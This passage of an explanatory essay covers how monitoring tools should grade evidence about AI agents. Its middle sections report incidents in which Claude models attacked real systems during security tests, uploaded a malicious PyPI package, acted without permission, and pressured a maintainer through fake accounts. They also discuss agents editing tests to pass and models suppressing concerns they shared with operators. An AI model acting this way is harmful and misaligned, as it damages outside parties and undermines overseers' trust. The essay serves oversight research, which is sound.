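| Share of violations the reviewer catches | 95% upper bound after 300 clean reviews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |

Medical researchers routinely make this correction. The plan for a coronavirus survey in England, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, assumed that its swabs would detect 65% of infections. At that detection rate, 317 negative tests in an area would rule out only a prevalence above 1.7%. The rule of three gives about 1.5% with the same correction, compared with 0.9% for a perfect test.

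AI reviewers may need a much larger correction. If a reviewer caught 44.3% of violations, the rate at which models retrieved sufficient evidence in *APTInvestBench*, the bound after 300 clean runs would be about 2.3%. This figure is only illustrative, because finding cyberattacks is a different task from checking an agent's emails. A firm can measure its own reviewer's detection rate by planting known violations among the runs and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the records never show a certain kind of violation, s is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough to bound how often it occurs.

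A tool must check every run to support the claim that every run complied. Similarly, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving the absence of disease with certainty would require a perfect test of every individual. A tool can report that the violation rate is probably below 1% and still mark full compliance as undecidable.

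### Whether a tool full of unknowns is useful

There is a serious objection to "unknown" labels, and no good answer to it if the label is all the tool reports. A manager who opens a dashboard and sees "unknown" beside half the claims may well stop opening it. The manager still has to decide whether to keep the agent running, and even an honest tool gives no protection if nobody reads it.

An "unknown" label is much more useful when it comes with a reason and a next step, such as "Unknown: the grant log for 15:00–16:00 is missing; ask the identity team for a backup." The tool can also put the unknowns that could hide serious harm at the top and group the rest.

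Partial answers are also useful. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, distinguish "strong" compliance from "conditional" compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. In state D, the tool could report that the email complied if the lost log contained a matching grant. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) proposes checking privacy rules in stages, so that each pass over an incomplete log leaves fewer conditions to check later.

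If missing records counted as compliance, an operator could improve its results by keeping poor records or deleting logs. Even if the affected claims are graded "undecidable", an operator may prefer that to "contradicted", which is a good reason to report every lost log as a separate failure. The firm can also set a rule for what happens while a claim is undecided, such as having the gateway hold any email whose approval it can't confirm.

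Someone will have to close many of these cases without better evidence. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, warns that later readers tend to read too much into the resulting status and take "accepted" to mean "true". Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts. The free text in only 2 of them addressed why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could re-derive it or how to challenge it. If a manager decides to treat the email in state D as approved, the report should keep the verdict "undecidable" and add the manager's name, the date and the reason beside it.

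## Inferred claims: what a model or analyst concludes from the records

A manager who treats an email as approved without having its grant log is making an inference. Monitoring tools also make inferences, often without labelling them.

Suppose a coding agent's log shows three failed test runs, an edit to the test file and a fourth run that passed. A report on this run could contain four kinds of inference:

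| Statement in the report | Kind | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent fixed the login bug" | Summary | Whether the code works now or the test is weaker |
| "Suspicion score: 0.8" | Score | How often runs with this score turn out to be bad |
| "The tests failed because a library was missing" | Cause | Whether they would have passed with the library |
| "The agent changed the test to hide the bug" | Motive | Why the agent edited the file |

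A summary is the easiest inferred claim to miss because it looks like a shorter version of the log. If the log records only that the agent edited a file and that the tests then passed, describing the problem as "fixed" adds a conclusion that could be wrong.

### Why a tool should store inferences separately

A tool could put all four statements in the same list as the log entries, since they concern the same run. The argument against doing this has four premises:

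1. An inference needs an assumption as well as records. "The agent weakened the test" assumes that the edit removed a check the code would have failed.
2. The assumption can be false even if every record is accurate. The original test may have been wrong, and the agent may have corrected it.
3. Checking an observation means going back to the record, while checking an inference also means testing the assumption. A reader who sees only "weakened the test" in a list of events won't know that there is an assumption to test.
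4. People and programs build further conclusions on whatever a tool stores as fact. A model that summarises the week's events might cite "weakened the test" as evidence that the agent is untrustworthy, even if an earlier suspicion about the agent produced that entry.

A tool that stores an inference as an observation hides the step most likely to be wrong, and may let a conclusion count as evidence for itself. Tools should store each conclusion separately from the records, with links to the records it is based on and the name and version of the rule or model that produced it. If that rule or model turns out to be faulty, someone can withdraw all its conclusions without changing the records.

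Software interprets a raw log before anyone reads it. For example, a parser may treat exit code 1 as failure. People can still distinguish recorded claims from inferred ones if they can tell which steps a fixed rule performed, because they can rerun those steps and get the same result. That result can be wrong every time, so fixed rules need testing too.

### Four grades and three adapters

Gao gives fixed rules a grade of their own. The system reconstructs how coding agents use Skills, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. An agent might find a Skill but not load it, load it without its instructions, or finish with a plausible answer that nobody has checked. The system divides each use into eight stages, from the request to the outcome, and grades the claims about them:

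| Grade | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A source record or an outside check contains it directly | The log contains a call to the Skill |
| Derived | A fixed rule applied to observed records | This command belonged to the Skill, because its record names the Skill call as its parent |
| Inferred | An uncertain explanation from a model or rule of thumb | The command probably belonged to the Skill, because it ran just afterwards |
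| Experimental | An estimate from a declared controlled experiment | Agents pass more tests with the Skill than without it |

Gao tested the system on 126 runs: six small sets of project files, three coding agents and seven conditions, with one run for each combination. One condition was clean, four contained a planted failure, and two left the outcome unverified or gave conflicting evidence about it. For each agent, an adapter translated the log into a common format. The three adapters recovered very different things:

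| Agent | Runs where the adapter found a Skill | Planted failures with a failure-like event | Clean runs with a failure-like event | Planted failures placed at the right stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |

Codex returned the expected answer in all 42 of its runs, so it had clearly done the task even though its adapter found no Skill. Qoder's adapter reported something like a failure in every run, clean or failed, so its failure events don't help tell the two apart. A product page could still accurately advertise "failure events supported" for Qoder. Gao recommends testing each version of an adapter on runs with known results and treating untested versions as unsupported.

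#### Models reading the same runs

Separate false alarms arose when a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, diagnosed the collected cases, which included 18 clean ones, six for each agent. When the model read lightly structured raw events, it reported a failure in all 18 clean cases, and labelling the events more clearly made no difference. When it read the system's organised view, with stages and grades, it reported none.

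Organising the raw events can remove some of a model's errors but introduce others. With the organised view, the model got both the stage and the status right in 82 of 126 cases, compared with 72 with the raw events. But on instruction failures, it got 0 of 18 right with the organised view and 18 of 18 with the raw events.

The model's citations were less reliable than its answers. When it was also given the fixed rules' conclusions, it gave the right diagnosis in 125 cases, but the records it cited supported the diagnosis in only 89. On 19 traces from real use, it always cited records that existed, but they didn't support the relation it claimed in any of the 19. A link beside an inferred claim therefore doesn't show that the linked record supports it.

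Gao's design keeps a model's explanation in the "inferred" layer and does not let it overwrite a recorded fact or a conclusion from a fixed rule. The study lifted this restriction in one test to measure the risk, and the model made only one diagnosis worse, by naming a stage for a clean run that should have had none. The better evidence for the restriction is that models can fail to return a usable answer. A second model, DeepSeek-v4, completed only 228 of 378 requests; 111 timed out and 39 came back in the wrong format. A tool that keeps its fixed rules separate can still show a diagnosis when this happens.

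Models helped find problems that the rules didn't cover. The rules found nothing in 12 further cases, six of which contained an anomaly outside the rules. Qwen found four of the six anomalies with no false alarms, and DeepSeek found all six with one false alarm. Gao suggests having models propose such patterns and having people review them and turn the recurring ones into rules.

The study can't show how accurate the rules are in practice. The rules matched all 126 labels, but the same specification defined both the rules and the planted faults. The 126 cases repeat seven scenarios, and Gao ran each combination only once, so the results can't be used to estimate chance variation. Gao also didn't test whether people diagnose faults faster with the system, or run the controlled trials needed to grade a claim about a Skill's effect as "experimental".

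### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the scored claims prove true. Suppose a model gives 200 runs a probability that the agent broke a policy, and people then investigate every run. These figures are invented:

| Score | Runs | Runs with a violation | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0.20 |
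| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.30 |

The model is right about its low scores and overconfident about the rest. The usual summary, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs:

ECE = (100/200) × 0 + (60/200) × 0.20 + (40/200) × 0.30 = 0.12

A score can have a low ECE without being useful. Of the 200 runs, 52 (26%) had a violation, so a model that gave every run a score of 0.26 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which runs to investigate.

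*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore also applies the Brier score to agents' whole runs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each run's score and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and a lower result is better. In the example, the model's Brier score is 0.186, barely better than the 0.192 it would get by giving every run a score of 0.26. If the tool replaced each of the three scores with the actual share of runs at that score whose outcome was 1 (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the Brier score would fall to 0.156. The model ranked the runs well, but its scores were inaccurate, which a tool can correct once it has outcomes to compare them with.

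### How well models judge

Language models' stated confidence is often wrong in a predictable direction. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This is awkward for a monitoring tool because people most need help with the hard cases.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a model judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, but it only had to compare an agent's final answer with the known correct one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a harder task. Three other models analysed possible security flaws in code, and the jury labelled each analysis correct, partially correct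 or incorrect. The jury had the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer.

The jury's overall accuracy on the 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across all three models, people judged 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury labelled only 4 of those incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis that blamed a buffer overflow on hidden null characters, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character. When Li and colleagues made the rubric stricter, the jury labelled almost no analyses correct.

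The task was difficult for people too, but they did better. Two humans with the same material agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the jury's kappa with either of them was about 0.15. The jurors were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, and newer models may well judge better. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge was similarly lenient with agents' claims about their own work.

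#### Using a judge on a new agent

Even a well-tested judge can mislead when a firm applies it to a different agent. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors by their miss rate, the share of bad behaviour they fail to flag, and their false alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour they flag. Suppose a judge has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% for two agents, one of which breaks policy far more often:

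| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with a violation | 200 | 10 |
| Violations flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Clean runs flagged | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | about 14% |

A report that applied the 80% from agent A to flags on agent B would be badly wrong, even though the judge works equally well on both.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can also depend on the transcripts it reads, so a firm generally can't apply rates measured on one agent to another. It recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs, and reporting a range where the earlier measurements don't cover the new agent. This result is theoretical and still needs testing with live judges. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether a program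 that predicts success from a partial run stays calibrated on a new agent system. It reports that the answer depended on the new system, even within one benchmark.

The audit should count runs, not steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that all the steps in a run share one outcome, so they are no more independent than repeats of a single task.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

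Claims about a model's motive often depend on claims about what the model believed, which no log records. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, they did. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

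Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), stated as fact that Claude "believed" the registry was part of a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about belief based only on Claude's own statements. The transcript still contained the same reasoning about a simulation, but Anthropic had changed what it inferred from that reasoning about Claude's beliefs.

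Anthropic also had to correct two plain facts in the September assessment: how long the package stayed online and how many systems another model had entered. Checking records could settle both, but researchers had to run experiments to reassess the belief.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output from one run in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. For about 1% of its actions during the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real.

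In another, the researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to the upload, edited the evidence it saw and let it continue. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the edit. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model dropped its original upload plan every time, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

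The researchers also used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the tool translated an internal signal as "this is real". These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as only weakly suggestive.

A monitoring report could grade the claims about this run as follows:

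| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 published a malicious package | Observed | The transcript |
| Its reasoning repeatedly called the internet simulated | Observed | The text of the reasoning |
| Stronger signs of reality changed what it wrote much more than what it did | Experimental | The edited reruns |
| It read the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on | Inferred | The reruns and the 79% and 1% figures |
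| It knew that the internet was real | Unknown | Mixed answers and weak internal signals |

The model's own probability estimates were of little help. When the researchers asked how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. The target was in fact real, and the model had received no new evidence about it between the two answers.

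Experiments identified a likely cause more clearly for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of what remained was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. These results support the claim that clearer limits on authority would have changed the model's behaviour. They don't show that the model sincerely thought it had permission. It said it had permission in 75% of its answers, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

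The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more careful at first about a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its researchers as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". This is a good way to report an unknown belief because it leaves no doubt about the action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later found that in simulated versions of the incident the model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

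### "Never attempted to conceal"

Anthropic's September assessment gives two versions of one finding. It states in the introduction that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", and in the summary that the investigation found "no evidence" of "attempts to evade oversight". The first version is a claim about everything the models did and why, while the second reports the result of a search.

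The finding rests mainly on reading the transcripts and the reasoning in them. The assessment describes experiments on whether the models recognised real systems and whether they thought they had permission, but none was designed to test for concealment. Reading a transcript can still provide good evidence of overt steps, such as deleting a log, if it contains every tool call, but it provides weaker evidence of purpose. For example, Opus 4.7 called a function that probably deleted a user's account at the company it attacked, but a reader has to infer whether that step hid anything.

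The word "never" covers all seven runs in the four incidents, but some were read more closely than others. Four of the runs were by Opus 4.7, and Anthropic studied one of these most closely. The run by an early version of Opus 4.6 received only a limited assessment.

"Conceal" also has a narrow meaning here. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The model could do so without hiding its actions, but a reader who remembers only "no concealment" would probably be surprised.

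The finding also does not cover AISI's incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs there. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

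A monitoring report could word the September finding as "We found no attempt to hide actions in the transcripts of seven runs; we studied some of them less closely and ran no separate test for concealment." This wording is less reassuring than "never", but it would still be true if an eighth run contained such an attempt.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence about Mythos 5 came from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which people often confuse. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor given the chain of thought or the answer can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline can. Evidence that a chain of thought is faithful does not establish that a behaviour is monitorable, or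 vice versa.

The researchers' jury of OpenAI models failed to judge the security analyses reliably even with the reference answers, so its failure is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. When the researchers removed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, DeepSeek-14B changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random signals. This suggests that the signal influenced the answer, which is some evidence that the reasoning was faithful, though the difference is at the edge of statistical significance.

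The other half comes from a test of deference to authority. The researchers gave 398 exam questions to DeepSeek-14B and told it that an expert favoured a wrong option. It chose that option in 112 cases. It answered one history question correctly until the prompt mentioned a "Stanford professor". A monitor then correctly sorted 22 selected cases into swayed and unswayed.

The success is little evidence about the reasoning, because a rule that used only the final answers did equally well. Most of the reasoning texts (73%) mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show that the text describes how the expert's view affected the answer. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the model failed. The mechanism may be spread out, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

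Written reasoning is still useful evidence despite these problems. Anthropic's researchers trust it and the answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting them. In some cases the text clearly affects what a model does. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time, and when they inserted one that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. Because the researchers wrote those statements themselves, the test shows that reasoning can change what this model does, but it doesn't show that the model's own reasoning fully explains its actions.

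Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning list each link the claim depends on and say whether it is supported, unsupported or assumed. The links run from the model's computation to the text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. For the deference test, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the text as an account of how the model reached its answer.

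A monitoring tool can report a model's reasoning as something the model wrote: "Before the upload, the model wrote that the registry was simulated." The tool should also state whether it read the original text or a provider's summary, because a summary may have left out the model's doubts. "The model thought that the registry was simulated" is an inferred claim and should be reported as one, with the experimental evidence for and against it.

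## Rating the source and the content separately: the Admiralty Code

A transcript can record a model's words exactly even when they are false. Intelligence officers have a similar problem with informants, since an honest informant may be mistaken and a known liar may tell the truth. The Admiralty Code, also known as the NATO System, therefore gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

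The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the Royal Navy wanted uniform ratings so it could compare reports about the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. NATO still uses the scale, with some wording changes.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
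|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: "tried and trusted" | 1 | Completely credible (in older versions, "confirmed by other sources") |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable: "has proved unworthy of any confidence" | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or the target's usual behaviour |
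| F | Reliability cannot be judged: a new source | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) take the longer definitions from a 2003 NATO standard in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*. A report that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source is graded B2. F and 6 are not part of the ranking, although they come last on their scales. For example, a new informant starts at F but may turn out to be excellent.

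The officer who assigns the code is supposed to judge the letter and the number independently. If the officer marks a report as improbable only because the informant has lied before, the informant's history counts twice. The number should depend on how well the report fits everything else the officer knows.

On the Admiralty Code's number scale, levels 2 to 5 describe how likely a report is to be true, but level 1, "confirmed by other sources", describes the evidence for it. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) raises the case of a few sources that confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable thing. Such a report would qualify for a 1 but might be less likely to be true than a report rated 2.

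### How officers assign the codes

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the code in a US Army field exercise in 1968. According to Samet's summary of their results, fewer than half of the reports had any rating. Of the ratings officers assigned, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone accounted for 74%.

The officers may have used the scale properly despite these figures. Good sources tend to supply good information, and when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's reliability is the best guide to its truth. But in that case the number for content adds no information to the letter for source. A rating shared by three out of four reports also does little to help a commander choose between them.

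A follow-up by Baker and Mace is more worrying because it compared officers' ratings with the answers their instructors considered correct. Officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple questions did not improve their ratings, so training and clearer instructions may not be enough to fix the number scale.

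### How officers read the codes

Samet tested how officers interpret codes that someone else has assigned. The subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 16 of whom had never used the scale in their work. They completed the same tasks twice, two weeks apart.

In one task, the captains read two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and decided which attack was more likely. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

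In another task, they gave the probability that a report with a given code was true. These are the averages for nine of the 25 codes in the task:

| | Information rated 1 | Information rated 3 | Information rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source rated A | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Source rated C | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Source rated E | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

One step down the number scale lowered the average probability by about 0.15, and one step down the letter scale lowered it by about 0.07. The captains therefore gave the information rating about twice as much weight as the source rating.

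Individual captains disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. When they saw only the label "fairly reliable", their probabilities ranged from 0.40 (more likely false than true) to 0.80, and they ranged just as widely for "possibly true". However, the captains agreed closely on the order of the codes, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. The scale therefore communicated the relative quality of reports fairly well, but it was poor at communicating how good any one report was.

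Many captains also misread F, treating an untested source as a bad one. Samet asked them how likely a report with each letter was to have each number. Ten captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected a report from an F source to be "improbable" more than twice as often as "confirmed" (0.21 against 0.09, after scaling the answers to add up to 1). A monitoring tool that displays "not tested" could easily cause the same misunderstanding.

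Kelly and colleagues describe a comparison of the captains' answers to the two tasks. A captain who judged an attack reported as A3 more likely than one reported as C1 should also have given A3 a higher probability. In about a third of cases, the answers conflicted or the two probabilities were equal, and most captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. Yet their probabilities were fairly stable between the two sessions. Evidently, a reader can give steady answers to one question and still use the code differently when the question changes.

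#### Codes whose letter and number disagree

Codes such as A5 and E1 might be especially hard to interpret, because one half is the best possible rating and the other is nearly the worst. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested this in two small experiments with a total of 57 intelligence analysts. The analysts judged how likely information with a given code was to be accurate, and later judged the same codes again. Their two answers differed more when the letter and number conflicted.

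Kelly and colleagues later found that this result may have come from how the researchers scored the differences. The scoring rule tended to give lower errors to judgements near 0 or 100, which are the kind that matching codes such as A1 and E5 produce. They therefore devised a new rule and ran larger experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States.

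Each participant saw six codes without any report attached. For each code, they rated information carrying it from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness. Under the new rule, both groups were most consistent on codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent on matching codes. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for moderate mismatches, 0.23 for strong ones and 0.30 for matching codes.

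This reversal is not conclusive either, because the new rule slightly penalises extreme judgements and so may be unfair to codes such as A1. Comparing C3 with A5 and E1 is a fairer test, since all three tend to produce middling judgements. Readers were more consistent on C3 than on A5 or E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. The experiments don't settle whether a conflict between the letter and the number makes readers less consistent.

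The results are clearer on the effect of question wording. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the code with the better source in all three pairs that the researchers compared: A5 over E1, A3 over C1, and C5 over E3. When asked how accurate the information was, they favoured E1 over A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs. The non-experts favoured the better source on trustworthiness in two of the three pairs but showed no clear preference on accuracy.

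A monitoring tool that labels a claim "trustworthy" may therefore lead people to think about who wrote the log, even if the label is meant to indicate that the claim is well supported. "Likely to be accurate" seems a safer label. It is also closer to what readers need, because accuracy ratings were the most consistent predictor of whether participants said they would use the information. However, the participants saw only the codes, and 38% of the analysts did not report being familiar with the scales. In real work, a report's content could matter much more than its code.

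### One probability or two ratings

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that rating systems of this kind hide the subjective part of an evaluation instead of guiding it. Two officers can assign a C3 for different reasons, and the code makes both judgements look like the output of a standard procedure. They would replace the fixed scale with guidelines that depend on the context. An evaluator would work through a list of questions about the source and the information, then give a numerical probability that the information is accurate. Irwin and Mandel also want the people who collect information to work more closely with the analysts who use it, and both to revise the evaluation when new information arrives.

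Mandel is also an author of the 2023 and 2025 experiments, so those studies are not fully independent of the critique. But Samet had reached a similar conclusion more than 40 years earlier and proposed using one number for the likelihood that a report is true. Twenty-one of the 37 captains also favoured a single scale.

A single probability removes the disagreement over what "possibly true" means, but the estimate can still be wrong. Samet acknowledged that training people to give calibrated probabilities would be difficult. An officer could obscure just as much with 0.7 as with C3 if nobody has checked the officer's probabilities.

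There is also a good case for keeping the two ratings, because they make reports easier to revise when a source proves unreliable. Suppose an officer rates 20 reports from one informant, then learns that the informant invented some of them. If each report has only a probability, an analyst can't tell how much that probability depended on the informant's reputation and has to re-evaluate all 20. With separate ratings, the analyst can change the letter on every report at once, then focus on those whose number depended on little besides the informant's word.

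E2 and A5 also call for different responses, though a single probability of 0.4 could represent either. An E2 is a reason to look for a better source on the same subject, while an A5 is a reason to find out quickly whether the source has made a rare mistake or the analysts have misunderstood the situation.

This defence is a reason to store the two judgements separately, but not to show readers a bare code. Samet drew a similar distinction, proposing that a probability accompany the report while the intelligence service continued to update its record of each source's accuracy. The service could also keep separate records for different kinds of information from the same source.

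Kelly and colleagues describe an alternative proposed by Icard, which rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Each of the nine combinations has its own description, so readers need not work out what a letter and a number mean together. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories, intended to separate facts from interpretations. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing such alternatives against the Admiralty Code.

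### Adapting the scale to agent records

The adaptation below is original reasoning from this evidence, not a published or tested method. Its main advantage over the wartime version is that an overseer can often measure a log's accuracy, while an intelligence officer usually has to estimate an informant's.

| Admiralty Code | Equivalent for an agent record | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | The writer's measured error rates for this kind of entry | "No false entries in 300 checked; 27 of 300 known calls missing" |
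| F | Nobody has measured them for this version | "Accuracy not tested" |
| 1 | A record from an independent writer shows the same event | "Matches the mail provider's log" |
| 2 to 3 | Other records fit the claim, but none shows the event | "No conflict found; no direct confirmation" |
| 4 to 5 | Another record contradicts it | "The agent's log has no such email" |
| 6 | There is no other record to compare it with | "Only the harness recorded this" |

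This version merges some of the middle levels, because readers disagree so much about words like "possibly" that the extra levels add little. It also replaces the letters with rates, because a single letter would be misleading for many logs. A log can be accurate in what it contains and still leave out a great deal, as SWE-agent's did in the *Hearsay* benchmark.

The overseer can measure these rates by triggering known events and comparing them with the log, as Datadog did with Copilot Studio. The test should cover the kinds of entry that matter, because a log that records 10,000 routine file reads correctly may still record blocked emails incorrectly or not at all.

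The cause of the errors matters too. A harness that drops one entry in 100 at random is what Icard calls imprecise. An agent that can edit the log might also remove only one entry in 100, but that entry could be the one showing that it leaked a file. The error rate is the same in both logs, but only in the first does it help estimate the chance that a leak went unrecorded. Graders should therefore give a measured error rate little weight if the agent, or anyone else with a reason to hide something, can alter the record.

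Since the harness is usually the only writer, a tool that applied this scheme correctly would give many claims a 6. Giving them a 2 because they look plausible would repeat the likely mistake of the officers who rated almost everything B2.

#### An accurate gateway reports something implausible

Suppose an agent has emailed only colleagues for a year, and the mail gateway then logs that it sent customers.csv to a newspaper. Under the old definition, the report rates a 5 because it conflicts with the agent's usual behaviour. A tool that averaged the gateway's A with the 5 would get something like C3 and might put the alert in the middle of a list, where it could be missed.

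As with an AI judge's flags, whether to believe the entry depends on how rare such emails are and how often the gateway logs one by mistake. Let p be the share of emails that really go to newspapers, d the share of those that the gateway logs correctly, and f the share of all other emails that it wrongly logs as going to a newspaper. The probability that the entry is true is then

P(true) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

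Suppose one email in 10,000 goes to a newspaper and the gateway logs 99% of those correctly. If it also wrongly logs one in every 100,000 other emails as sent to a newspaper, a million emails will produce 99 true entries and about 10 false ones, so an entry has a 91% chance of being true. If it wrongly logs one in every 1,000, there will still be 99 true entries but about 1,000 false ones, and the chance falls to 9%.

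Both gateways log the destination correctly for at least 99.8% of emails, so an officer would probably give each of them an A. But whether the alert is likely to be true depends on a difference between them that the grade doesn't show. The overseer needs the error rate for this particular kind of entry, and when the event is rare, that rate must be very low for the alert to be likely true.

Even a 9% chance that customer data has leaked may justify an immediate check with the mail provider. The tool should show the alert near the top, along with the gateway's error rate and the reason the entry is surprising. The Admiralty Code's lowest credibility rating covers both unusual behaviour and conflicting records. The tool should keep them separate, because a conflicting record is evidence of a fault in one of the logs, while unusual behaviour is often what the overseer installed the tool to find.

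#### A gateway confirms what an unreliable agent reports

Suppose an agent's closing messages are wrong 40% of the time. If the agent reports that it sent a contract to the firm's lawyer, and the gateway's log shows a delivery to the lawyer with the contract's hash, the message would be an E1.

Samet's captains gave E1 an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.96 for A1. A similar discount for the agent's poor record would be a mistake here. If the gateway is accurate and the overseer knows the email came from the agent's account, the gateway's log would justify the claim even if the agent had written nothing.

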